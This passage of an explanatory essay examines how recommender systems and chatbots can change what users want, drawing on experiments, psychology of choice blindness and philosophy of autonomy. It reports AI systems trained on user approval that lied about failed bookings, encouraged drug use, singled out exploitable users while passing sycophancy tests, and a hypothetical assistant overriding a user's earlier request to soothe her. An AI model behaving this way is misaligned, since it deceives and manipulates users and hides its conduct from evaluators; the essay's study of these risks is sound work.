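A much simpler strategy got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts, a third of the session, and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce a system that tampers with users even when safer strategies do about as well. But the simple strategy also polarised people somewhat, because about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side. The comparison doesn't measure how many clicks a system would lose by avoiding influence altogether.

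The simulation also doesn't distinguish preferences from beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and the only thing that changes in their simulated users is how likely they are to click. They illustrate the difficulty with two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos.

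Polarisation on a real platform wouldn't prove that the platform's software had learned such a strategy. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes models in which people move towards content they agree with and away from content they reject. In many of these models, people split into two opposing camps even when they all see the same content.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

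Chatbots can have an influence incentive too if developers train them on their users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users, whose responses came from other language models. It had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most cases. Within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in all four settings that the researchers tried:

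- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do things such as take drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed even with extreme views.

The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to pick out these users from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when their background didn't suggest they were gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

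Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75 per cent of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but made the model look better on the tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

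Little of this is preference change in the strict sense. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the booking users acquired a false belief. The users unsure about smoking made a different choice after hearing a one-sided account, which may have changed only their beliefs about the risks. The remark about the weather comes closest to preference change, since it could make someone less keen on the trip without being false, though it might only draw their attention to a drawback.

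The experiment also used simulated users and covered only conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They expect better training methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Evidence from real users

Some companies have trained chatbots on feedback from real users, but the published results measure whether users approved of the replies, not whether their preferences changed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a message. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Giving these reactions a small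 weight in training increased them by 9.7 per cent, although the plausible range is from under 1 per cent to almost 19. A larger weight increased them by 28 per cent, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The biggest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also learned to say "bye" more often because people often react with a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the larger weight said it in 2.8 per cent of its messages, compared with 0.7 per cent for the ordinary version. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. These results confirm that training on real reactions can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. They don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since people with the same tastes as before might give more hearts to a more cheerful chatbot.

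OpenAI had a similar problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it, which is weak evidence of safety for a model trained partly to win users' approval.

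In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But as Bob's case shows, a longer horizon also increases the incentive to change what satisfies people.

Two papers examine how much ordinary training contributes to sycophancy. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people will prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising for such a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence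 about where the tendency begins. One study found it in models that had not yet had feedback training, but a later check of OpenAI's models did not. A comparison of 17 models found that feedback training strengthens it.

Sycophancy mostly means agreeing with what people already think or want. It might make a preference harder to change, much as lock-in does, but none of this research tracked users over time to test that.

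Future models could be trained to adapt to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that they should be, partly by learning continuously from signals such as engagement. She accepts that this could manipulate people and lock in their values, but thinks developers can manage the risk by keeping safety limits that apply to everyone. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on them on average. It often has a good deal of information about its users, so it can learn what works on each kind of person.

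### Steering people on purpose

Advertisers and political campaigns can also deliberately use AI to change what people want, for example through sponsored chatbots. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this needs no special theory, because developers can reward a system for the result they want. Some already reward systems for purchases. In such cases someone has chosen the direction of the influence, and the system's instructions or reward function may contain evidence of that choice.

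An influence incentive leaves no such evidence. The reward function in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation counted clicks and included nothing about politics. The system pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right because this earned more clicks from each group. An investigator who looked only at the average user might have found no political bias, and the developers could have truthfully said they never intended any. That defence would weaken if they learned of the effect and kept rewarding clicks.

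## Why does a changed preference feel like one's own?

The developers of a feed may not know that it is changing what its users want, and the users may not notice either. Psychologists have found that people often miss such changes in themselves, and that they can do so in three ways. The casual jogger whose video feed has left them longing to run marathons may not realise that the videos affected them. They may think they have had the wish for years. Or they may know that they watched the videos and that their wishes changed, but attribute the change to their own competitive streak. These mistakes need different corrections. A diary from the year before would show the jogger that the wish is new, but not where it came from.

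### Missing the influence

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements by guessing at plausible causes. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

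In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean" with "moon", for example, was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it or that they like the box.

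Neither study shows a changed preference, because the shoppers formed a false belief about quality and the students only thought of a word. An experiment on liking comes closer to showing one. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group thought his accent had made them like him less, and did not realize that his coldness had made them dislike the accent.

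Nisbett and Wilson admitted picking situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can know a great deal about how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, which differed in nine features, such as size or kitchen quality. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match) was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists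 had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw the same choices estimated the weights less accurately, even though they could earn a bonus for getting them right. The participants therefore seem to have known something about themselves that they couldn't have learned just by watching what they chose.

This is good evidence that people know what matters to them when they choose, at least when they have been told to pay attention to it. But Morris and colleagues didn't test whether people know how those things came to matter to them. Someone may know how much they care about having a good kitchen without knowing that a year of cookery videos made them care.

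### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed an effect of position only across the group, so any one shopper might have been right about their own reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify this mistake in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

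People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent on the most generous count. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some explained their supposed choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness" and later found it with tastes and smells too. People noticed no more than half of the swaps even when the two flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

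In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on the kind of judgement developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the software sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps.

The headline figures may overstate how many people are unaware of the swap, because some may notice it but be too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out, but Wu's results are less clear. When every sign of awareness is counted, 40 per cent of the participants had some inkling of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of people's pupils which suggests that some register a swap without reporting it.

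A deeper objection is that people may have had no firm preference to lose, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the judgements developers collect for RLHF reflect no genuine opinion. This is plausible for choices between strangers' faces or unfamiliar chatbot answers, but less convincing for political views, which people may have held for years.

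### When the new view lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick on political views and checked whether the effect lasted. Participants in Sweden used a tablet to rate 12 policies, such as free homework help for all pupils, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). An experimenter then went through four of the ratings with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each rating, while the others also had to give their reasons. Everyone rated the policies again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

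In each of two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people accepted about half of the false ratings as their own. A week later, 41 per cent of those answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side from the person's original view, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of the ratings that the software had not changed.

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept false ratings on questions where they had been less sure. Counting every false rating, including those that people corrected, is fairer because the software chose at random which ratings to alter. On that measure, the false feedback moved people's views by 12 or 13 points at first. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

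Across all the false ratings, having to give reasons made no clear difference. Among people who accepted a false rating, those who had given reasons for it did shift further, by roughly 30 points at first instead of 20, which fits Bem's idea that people learn their views from their own words. But people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more of the false ratings, so those who still accepted them may have been different from the start.

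Evidence from simpler choices is mixed on how long changed preferences last. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which false feedback changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Sharot and colleagues found that people's blind choices between holiday destinations still affected their ratings two to three years later.

The political ratings measure attitudes, so some of the change may have been in beliefs rather than in preferences. Someone who has just argued for free homework help may come to think it would work better than they had assumed. The participants also started with a false belief about what they themselves had answered a few minutes earlier. A chatbot that wrongly summarised a user's earlier views might have a similar effect, but nobody tested that here.

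### Misremembering one's earlier views

People can lose track of a change in their views even when nobody tampers with their answers. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described by Nisbett and Wilson, high school students gave their views on 30 issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed busing in groups of three who agreed on the issue. A fourth student, secretly working with the researchers, argued persistently for the other side.

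Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately. But the former supporters recalled having been against busing all along, and they remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents remembered.

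These students knew they had heard the arguments. Most said the discussion had made them more aware of the issues or supported the view they already held, but none said it had changed their mind. Bem and a colleague found something similar in 1970 with students who wrote essays against their own views. The students' opinions shifted, but they mistakenly remembered holding the new opinion a week earlier.

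A false memory doesn't prove that the students felt nothing as their views changed, since they may have noticed and then forgotten. The discussion may have changed their beliefs about what busing would do, as well as how much they cared about integration.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) summarises one explanation, which the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989. According to Ross, people work out their old views from what they think now, rather than looking them up in memory, by asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume that such views are stable, they conclude that they have always thought this way. People make similar mistakes about how satisfied they used to be with someone they were dating. On this theory, a gradual change would be easy to miss, because each time people looked back they would start from their latest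 view.

### Taking the credit

Some people know about both the influence and its result, and still attribute the result to themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1966 experiment in which participants took electric shocks of increasing strength. Those who had first swallowed a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much current as those who had no pill to blame for these symptoms.

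When an interviewer pointed out that they had taken more shock than average, participants tended to give a personal reason. A typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. After hearing the researchers' theory, participants typically said that many people probably did react that way, but that they had not.

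This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from a few interviews after the experiment and concerns how much pain people would put up with, not what they wanted. But if people react the same way to influences on their preferences, a warning that feeds can change what users want might convince them only that feeds change what other users want.

### Why a want does not reveal its origin

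Someone who believes that a certain running shoe prevents injuries can ask themselves how they know. They have reason to doubt the belief if all they remember is an article that turns out to have been an advertisement, or if they can't think of any support for it.

Someone who wants to run a marathon can ask themselves why, but they will usually think of what makes marathons attractive, such as the crowds and the challenge. These attractions are real however the wish arose, so they don't show where it came from. The students who said they liked the Tide box gave the same kind of answer. A wish that began with a parent's love of running can feel just like one that began with a feed, because both draw attention to the same attractions and make the person want to train.

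Nisbett and Wilson's position allows for this. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubted people's explanations of these.

Instrumental preferences are easier to trace than intrinsic ones because they depend on beliefs. People may also remember how an intrinsic preference began, such as when a friend took them to a race. But that memory is a belief about the preference, and it can be false. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after initially denying it.

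### Do people notice when their beliefs change?

If beliefs were much easier to keep track of, people would notice when their beliefs changed. Wolfe and Williams tested this in two experiments with 128 and 117 students, all of whom had taken a clear position on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams distinguish this belief about what works from how people feel about spanking. Between 6 and 11 weeks later, the students read a text that argued for one side, reported their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.

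The table shows the average answers of students whose text contradicted their original belief. The scale runs from 1 to 9, where 1 means the firmest version of the student's original position and 5 means unsure.

| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Second experiment | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In both experiments, the students' memory of their old belief had moved about three-quarters of the way towards the new one. Some of this may be ordinary forgetting, since they had given the original answer weeks earlier in a longer survey. But students whose text agreed with them misremembered their original answer by only about 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 for those in the table, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the shift.

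People also make mistakes about where their beliefs came from. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Can Lead to False Memories* describes how, in a study conducted the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, voters "remembered" news stories that the researchers had made up. So a person could trace a belief to a report that never existed.

These results undermine the idea that people reliably notice when a belief changes but not when a preference does. None of these experiments compared the two directly, and the one on beliefs found much the same failure to notice as the ones on attitudes. Beliefs still differ from preferences in that people can check the evidence for a belief without remembering that it changed. Students in the second spanking experiment could list about four pieces of evidence from the text they had just read, and they could have judged that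 evidence even if they had forgotten what they used to think.

An intrinsic preference doesn't depend on evidence in this way. If the jogger finds an old diary and works out that the feed created their wish, they may well still want to run marathons. They would then have to decide whether the way the wish arose is a reason to give it up.

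## Why can a changed preference not be fact-checked?

If a jogger discovers that a video feed created their wish to run marathons, they can't look up whether the wish is correct, as they could with a claim about running shoes. Fact-checkers have well-established methods for testing claims, but most of those methods don't apply to wants.

### What a fact-checker does

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into picking out a claim, finding evidence, and reaching a verdict with reasons. In *Our Process*, the American website FactCheck.org describes how its staff do this. They search transcripts and videos for factual statements, then ask the speaker for supporting evidence. If that evidence falls short, they do their own research in primary sources such as congressional records and employment statistics. In most cases, four people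 who had no part in writing the story review it before publication.

In the jogger's case, a feed full of running videos may not contain any claim to check. The jogger can make a claim, such as "I now want to run a marathon more than I did last year", but fact-checkers wouldn't normally check it. PolitiFact, another American site, doesn't check opinions, as Adair explained in *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013). Guo and colleagues give two examples of uncheckable statements: "cubist art is beautiful", because it is subjective, and "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect suitable evidence. According to *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), claims about personal experience are not assertions about the world.

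A claim that someone's preference has changed is either true or false, even if nobody can prove which. A jogger who says they want to run a marathon more than they used to is reporting their state of mind at two times. They could be mistaken, like the students who misremembered their old views on busing, and an old diary would be evidence. But confirming the claim would show only that the want has grown, not that it is correct, because a want doesn't describe the world and so can't be accurate or inaccurate.

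PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter rates whether a politician's position on an issue has changed a little, completely or not at all. Adair stresses that the rating is not a judgement about whether the politician should have changed. A fact-checker could similarly record how much the jogger's preference had changed, but could not determine whether it should have.

People still criticise wants, including their own, and regard some as more genuine than others. Philosophers have proposed several standards by which we might judge wants, as we judge beliefs by whether they are true.

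### What a fully informed person would want

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects vividly on all the relevant facts without anyone urging values on them. A desire that survives is rational. Like fact-checking, this test relies on facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, mentions someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, and who would presumably stop wanting it once they knew. The test might also remove a liking formed only by association. Someone who likes a brand because it always appears beside funny videos might like it less after dwelling on the fact that the brand had nothing to do with the jokes.

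But a fully informed person might be very different from the original one. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to solve a hard problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton's version avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were considering his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning.

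Shemmer objects that the adviser, who is the person's informed self, needs a standard for giving advice, and Railton doesn't supply one. An adviser who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self may want that self to suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the account circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the account was supposed to define. In another of Shemmer's examples, the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He then recommends conversion, but it would be unreasonable for the actual person to follow that advice.

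The facts probably don't settle whether a jogger should want to run marathons. The jogger could learn everything about training, injuries and how it feels to cross the finish line, and either preference would still be consistent with those facts. The person they were before the feed and the person they are now could both be fully informed and still disagree about whether to run one.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could be fully informed. Knowing what a way of life is like requires experiencing it as someone who lives that way, and comparing several lives would require holding conflicting points of view at once. Rosati adds that a person might hear what their informed self wants and reply that this informed self isn't really them.

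Carroll and colleagues consider building an AI system to serve a single "privileged" set of preferences, such as a person's preferences after correction for cognitive biases. Developers would then have to decide which set to privilege, which is itself a value judgement.

### What a person wants to want

Harry Frankfurt looked for the standard among a person's own desires. People have desires about their desires, and in his 1971 account, as Whittingham summarises it, a person acts autonomously when they act in line with these "higher-order volitions". An addict who takes a drug despite wanting not to act on the craving is acting against a higher-order volition.

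Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this idea to feeds. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a feed that created a taste for mushrooms would benefit that researcher. The same feed might not benefit someone who is happy to dislike them. Ashton and Franklin argue that tracing the cause of a preference change can't distinguish these cases.

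This standard has the advantage that no outsider has to decide what is good for anyone. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

But a system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they want to want (their meta-preferences). Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with apparent permission. They say nobody knows how easy this would be.

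Philosophers call the general problem the regress objection. If a desire becomes a person's own only when a higher desire approves it, then the higher desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a "decisive commitment" can end the series. He later appealed to "satisfaction", the absence of restlessness about one's motives or resistance to them. Satisfaction may stop the regress, but it is a poor safeguard against AI influence, because someone will be satisfied in this sense if a chatbot changes what they want and also calms their doubts about the change.

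### How the preference came about

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's answer to the regress with that of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, who look at how a person's desires came about. Dworkin held that people are autonomous only if they approve of their desires and manipulation or deception did not produce that approval. Christman mainly asks whether the person would have resisted the process that gave them the desire if they had paid attention to it at the time.

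Mele imagines two philosophers to argue that whether a value is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. Ann is devoted to her work because of values she developed herself over many years. Beth was less devoted until brainwashers hired by her dean gave her Ann's values overnight. Beth now approves of her devotion just as Ann does, so a psychologist who examined only their present desires would find no difference. Most people would still say that Beth's devotion is not her own.

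This comes closest to what bothers people about a desire that began with a social media feed, but it requires information people seldom have, since they often forget or misidentify what influenced them. A platform may have a log of every video it showed the jogger, but the log won't include the friend who talked about a race or the parent who ran every Sunday.

Even with a complete history, we would need a way to tell good histories from bad ones. Nobody chooses the influences that form their earliest tastes, and a child of keen runners may have had no more say than the jogger did. Christman's question relies on the person's own reaction instead of a list of acceptable influences, but someone who now loves running may look back fondly on the videos. Christman therefore adds that nothing may have impaired the person's ability to reflect. Applying that condition means judging which influences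 impair reflection, rather than judging the preference itself.

Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences raises the same issue without any manipulator. Someone who can't afford to travel may deliberately learn to enjoy walks near home, or may notice one day that they no longer care about travelling. Elster called the deliberate kind "character planning" and contrasted it with adaptation that happens without the person's knowledge, as in the fable of the fox and the grapes. Both leave the person content with what is available.

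Elster worried that people's contentment seems to justify whatever arrangement they have adapted to. For the same reason, if a feed has shaped what people expect, their satisfaction with its videos is weak evidence that it offers the right ones. Yet adapting without noticing can be harmless, as when a fifty-year-old has gradually stopped wanting to be an Olympic sprinter.

### Approving of the change afterwards

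It would be simpler to wait and ask the person whether they are glad they changed, but this can go wrong. People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which Carroll and colleagues give as the main reason for judging an AI system by a person's final preferences. They illustrate the problem with the example of a woman called Alice.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. After a while, she asks it to forget this and help her order fast food. In the example, developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly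 satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

Her approval can't settle whether the influence was good for her, because the influence produced it. If soothing her would have left her content whether or not it was good for her, her contentment shows only that the soothing worked. Carroll and colleagues write that optimizing for a person's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" for influence, because what the person wanted earlier doesn't count. With this objective, even a system that plans only one step ahead would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

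The earlier Alice could still have been wrong. Suppose her worries came from an eating disorder and a therapist calmed them. Her later contentment would then look like recovery, even though the therapist's influence produced it. Approval that comes from an influence can be reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence that the influence was good.

The philosopher L. A. Paul studied a similar difficulty in what she calls "transformative experiences". Having a first child, for example, can teach people what being a parent is like for them, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and can also change what they care about. They then judge parenthood by standards that it helped to create. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness as another example, which can change even a person's meta-preferences.

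Few parents would say their child manipulated them into loving it, so a change of standards isn't by itself a sign that something went wrong. Paul suggests that people can choose an experience like parenthood partly to discover who they will become. That may suit prospective parents, who know a great change is coming, but it doesn't help Alice, who asked for help with her diet and never chose to find out what she would be like without her worries.

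### What can still be checked

People can still use facts to criticize a preference that depends on a belief. The example leaves open how the assistant soothed Alice. If it told her that fast food would not affect her condition, a doctor could correct that, and her worries might well return. But if it told her that life is short and that she deserved to enjoy her meals, a doctor would have little to correct, since she might know the risks as well as before and mind them less.

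A friend could also point out that what Alice wants now contradicts her first request, which is on record, much as the Flip-O-Meter does when politicians change their positions. The reminder might make her reconsider. But the contradiction doesn't show which of the two wants she should give up, and once Alice has been soothed, she can resolve it by saying that she used to worry too much.

### True statements that mislead

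People can also acquire false beliefs without reading anything false, so the contrast with misinformation is less sharp than it looks. In *Science* in 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook posts had affected Americans' willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. According to a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, they first surveyed thousands of people to measure how 130 headlines affected their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict how 13,206 links had affected the site's roughly 233 million American users in early 2021.

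Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but they received only 0.3 per cent of views (8.7 million of 2.7 billion). The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines, many from mainstream outlets, lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, reached more than 50 million people and got over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

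In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen roughly estimates that 3 million more people might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged content. Both this figure and the 46-fold difference are projections from people's stated intentions, not counts of vaccinations. The large gap in views is more certain, and it accounts for almost all of the 46-fold difference.

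In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) studied a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users. They found that mainstream articles especially popular with people who also shared fake news were more likely than other articles from the same outlets to contain the same narratives as false stories. This fits the idea that people use true reports to support misleading claims, though sharing patterns can't show why any particular person shared an article.

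A *Washington Post* headline, for example, reported that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was true, but it is to be expected once most people have had an effective vaccine. Suppose 80 of every 100 people are vaccinated and each of the other 20 is three times as likely to die. For every 80 deaths among the vaccinated there will be 60 among the unvaccinated, so the vaccinated account for 57 per cent of deaths even though the vaccine cuts the risk of death by two-thirds.

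Fact-checkers do deal with statements that mislead without fabricating anything. PolitiFact's "half true" rating covers claims that leave out important details or take things out of context. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, classified 2,052 misleading messages that fact-checkers had examined, using labels that an AI model proposed and people then checked. Only 330 (16 per cent) misled mainly through fabricated or altered content. Unsupported conclusions, exaggeration and omission were each more common.

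Fact-checkers can't check everything, however. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that a search for fact-checks of 135 false or misleading narratives about the 2022 American elections found them for only 63. The search may have missed some because it covered only the first ten Google results and included only outlets with high credibility ratings. Getting corrections to readers is also a problem. FactCheck.org sent its findings to Meta, which used them to limit the spread of false posts, until the partnership ended in April 2025.

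These limits are serious, but they restrict only how much fact-checkers can do and how many people they reach. Fact-checkers can still compare a misleading message with the evidence. Yi defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation that a message encourages and the one that the evidence supports. A reader of the *Tribune* article may conclude that vaccines often kill healthy people, and safety data can show that this is wrong. The same reader may instead start to care much more about avoiding a rare harm from a vaccine they chose to have than about avoiding a more likely harm from an infection they did nothing to bring about. Safety data can show how likely each harm is, but not how much the reader should care about avoiding it.

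## Can talking or writing with AI shift values and attitudes?

Researchers can measure how much people care about something, such as avoiding a rare harm, and test whether contact with an AI system changes it, even though facts alone can't determine how much people should care. Three experiments published in 2026 looked for such changes, one in general values, one in moral judgements of particular acts, and one in attitudes to social and political issues. They reached different conclusions about how long the changes last.

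### Values after a neutral conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether people's values shift after talking to a chatbot instructed not to take sides. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas posted online, each involving a conflict between personal interests and ties to other people. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. In another, a 23-year-old who pays half the family's rent and looks after a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease on a place two hours away. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered questions about their own values.

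Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words. The researchers had compiled it from the three models' output, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

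To measure values, the researchers asked participants to rate how much they resembled the people in 19 short portraits, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some portraits described personal values, such as achievement and independence, and others social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Someone who gives every portrait a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every portrait a 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then subtracted the score for social values from the score for personal ones.

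All the groups initially leaned towards social values. After the second dilemma, people who had talked to a chatbot leaned towards personal ones. Compared with people who had only read a text, they had shifted by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64 to 70 per cent of it. Most of the change came from "self-enhancement", the values concerned with achievement and power. Participants didn't report caring much less about others, but the values concerned with others lost relative weight, mainly because people's average rating rose.

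The shift had nearly disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. The chatbot groups' scores ranged from 0.06 points below the readers' to 0.08 points above. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers' scores rising by 0.11, and the rest came from the chatbot groups' scores falling by 0.20 to 0.27. With only 50 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a small lasting effect.

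This experiment comes closest to measuring what people want, because the portraits describe general aims and don't mention the dilemmas. But it may have detected a change in attention. Rahman and colleagues think the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent in people's minds, much as in Dietrich and List's cake example. They also didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift affected anyone's advice.

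The cause of the shift is also unclear. The chatbot users spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and that extra thinking time might have had the same effect without a chatbot. The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared all three with the same 50 readers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models share a leaning towards values common in rich Western countries. That is plausible, but the readers also saw text from the same models. Participants reused some of their chatbot's words and ideas in their advice, but how much they reused didn't explain how far their values shifted.

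### Moral judgements two weeks later

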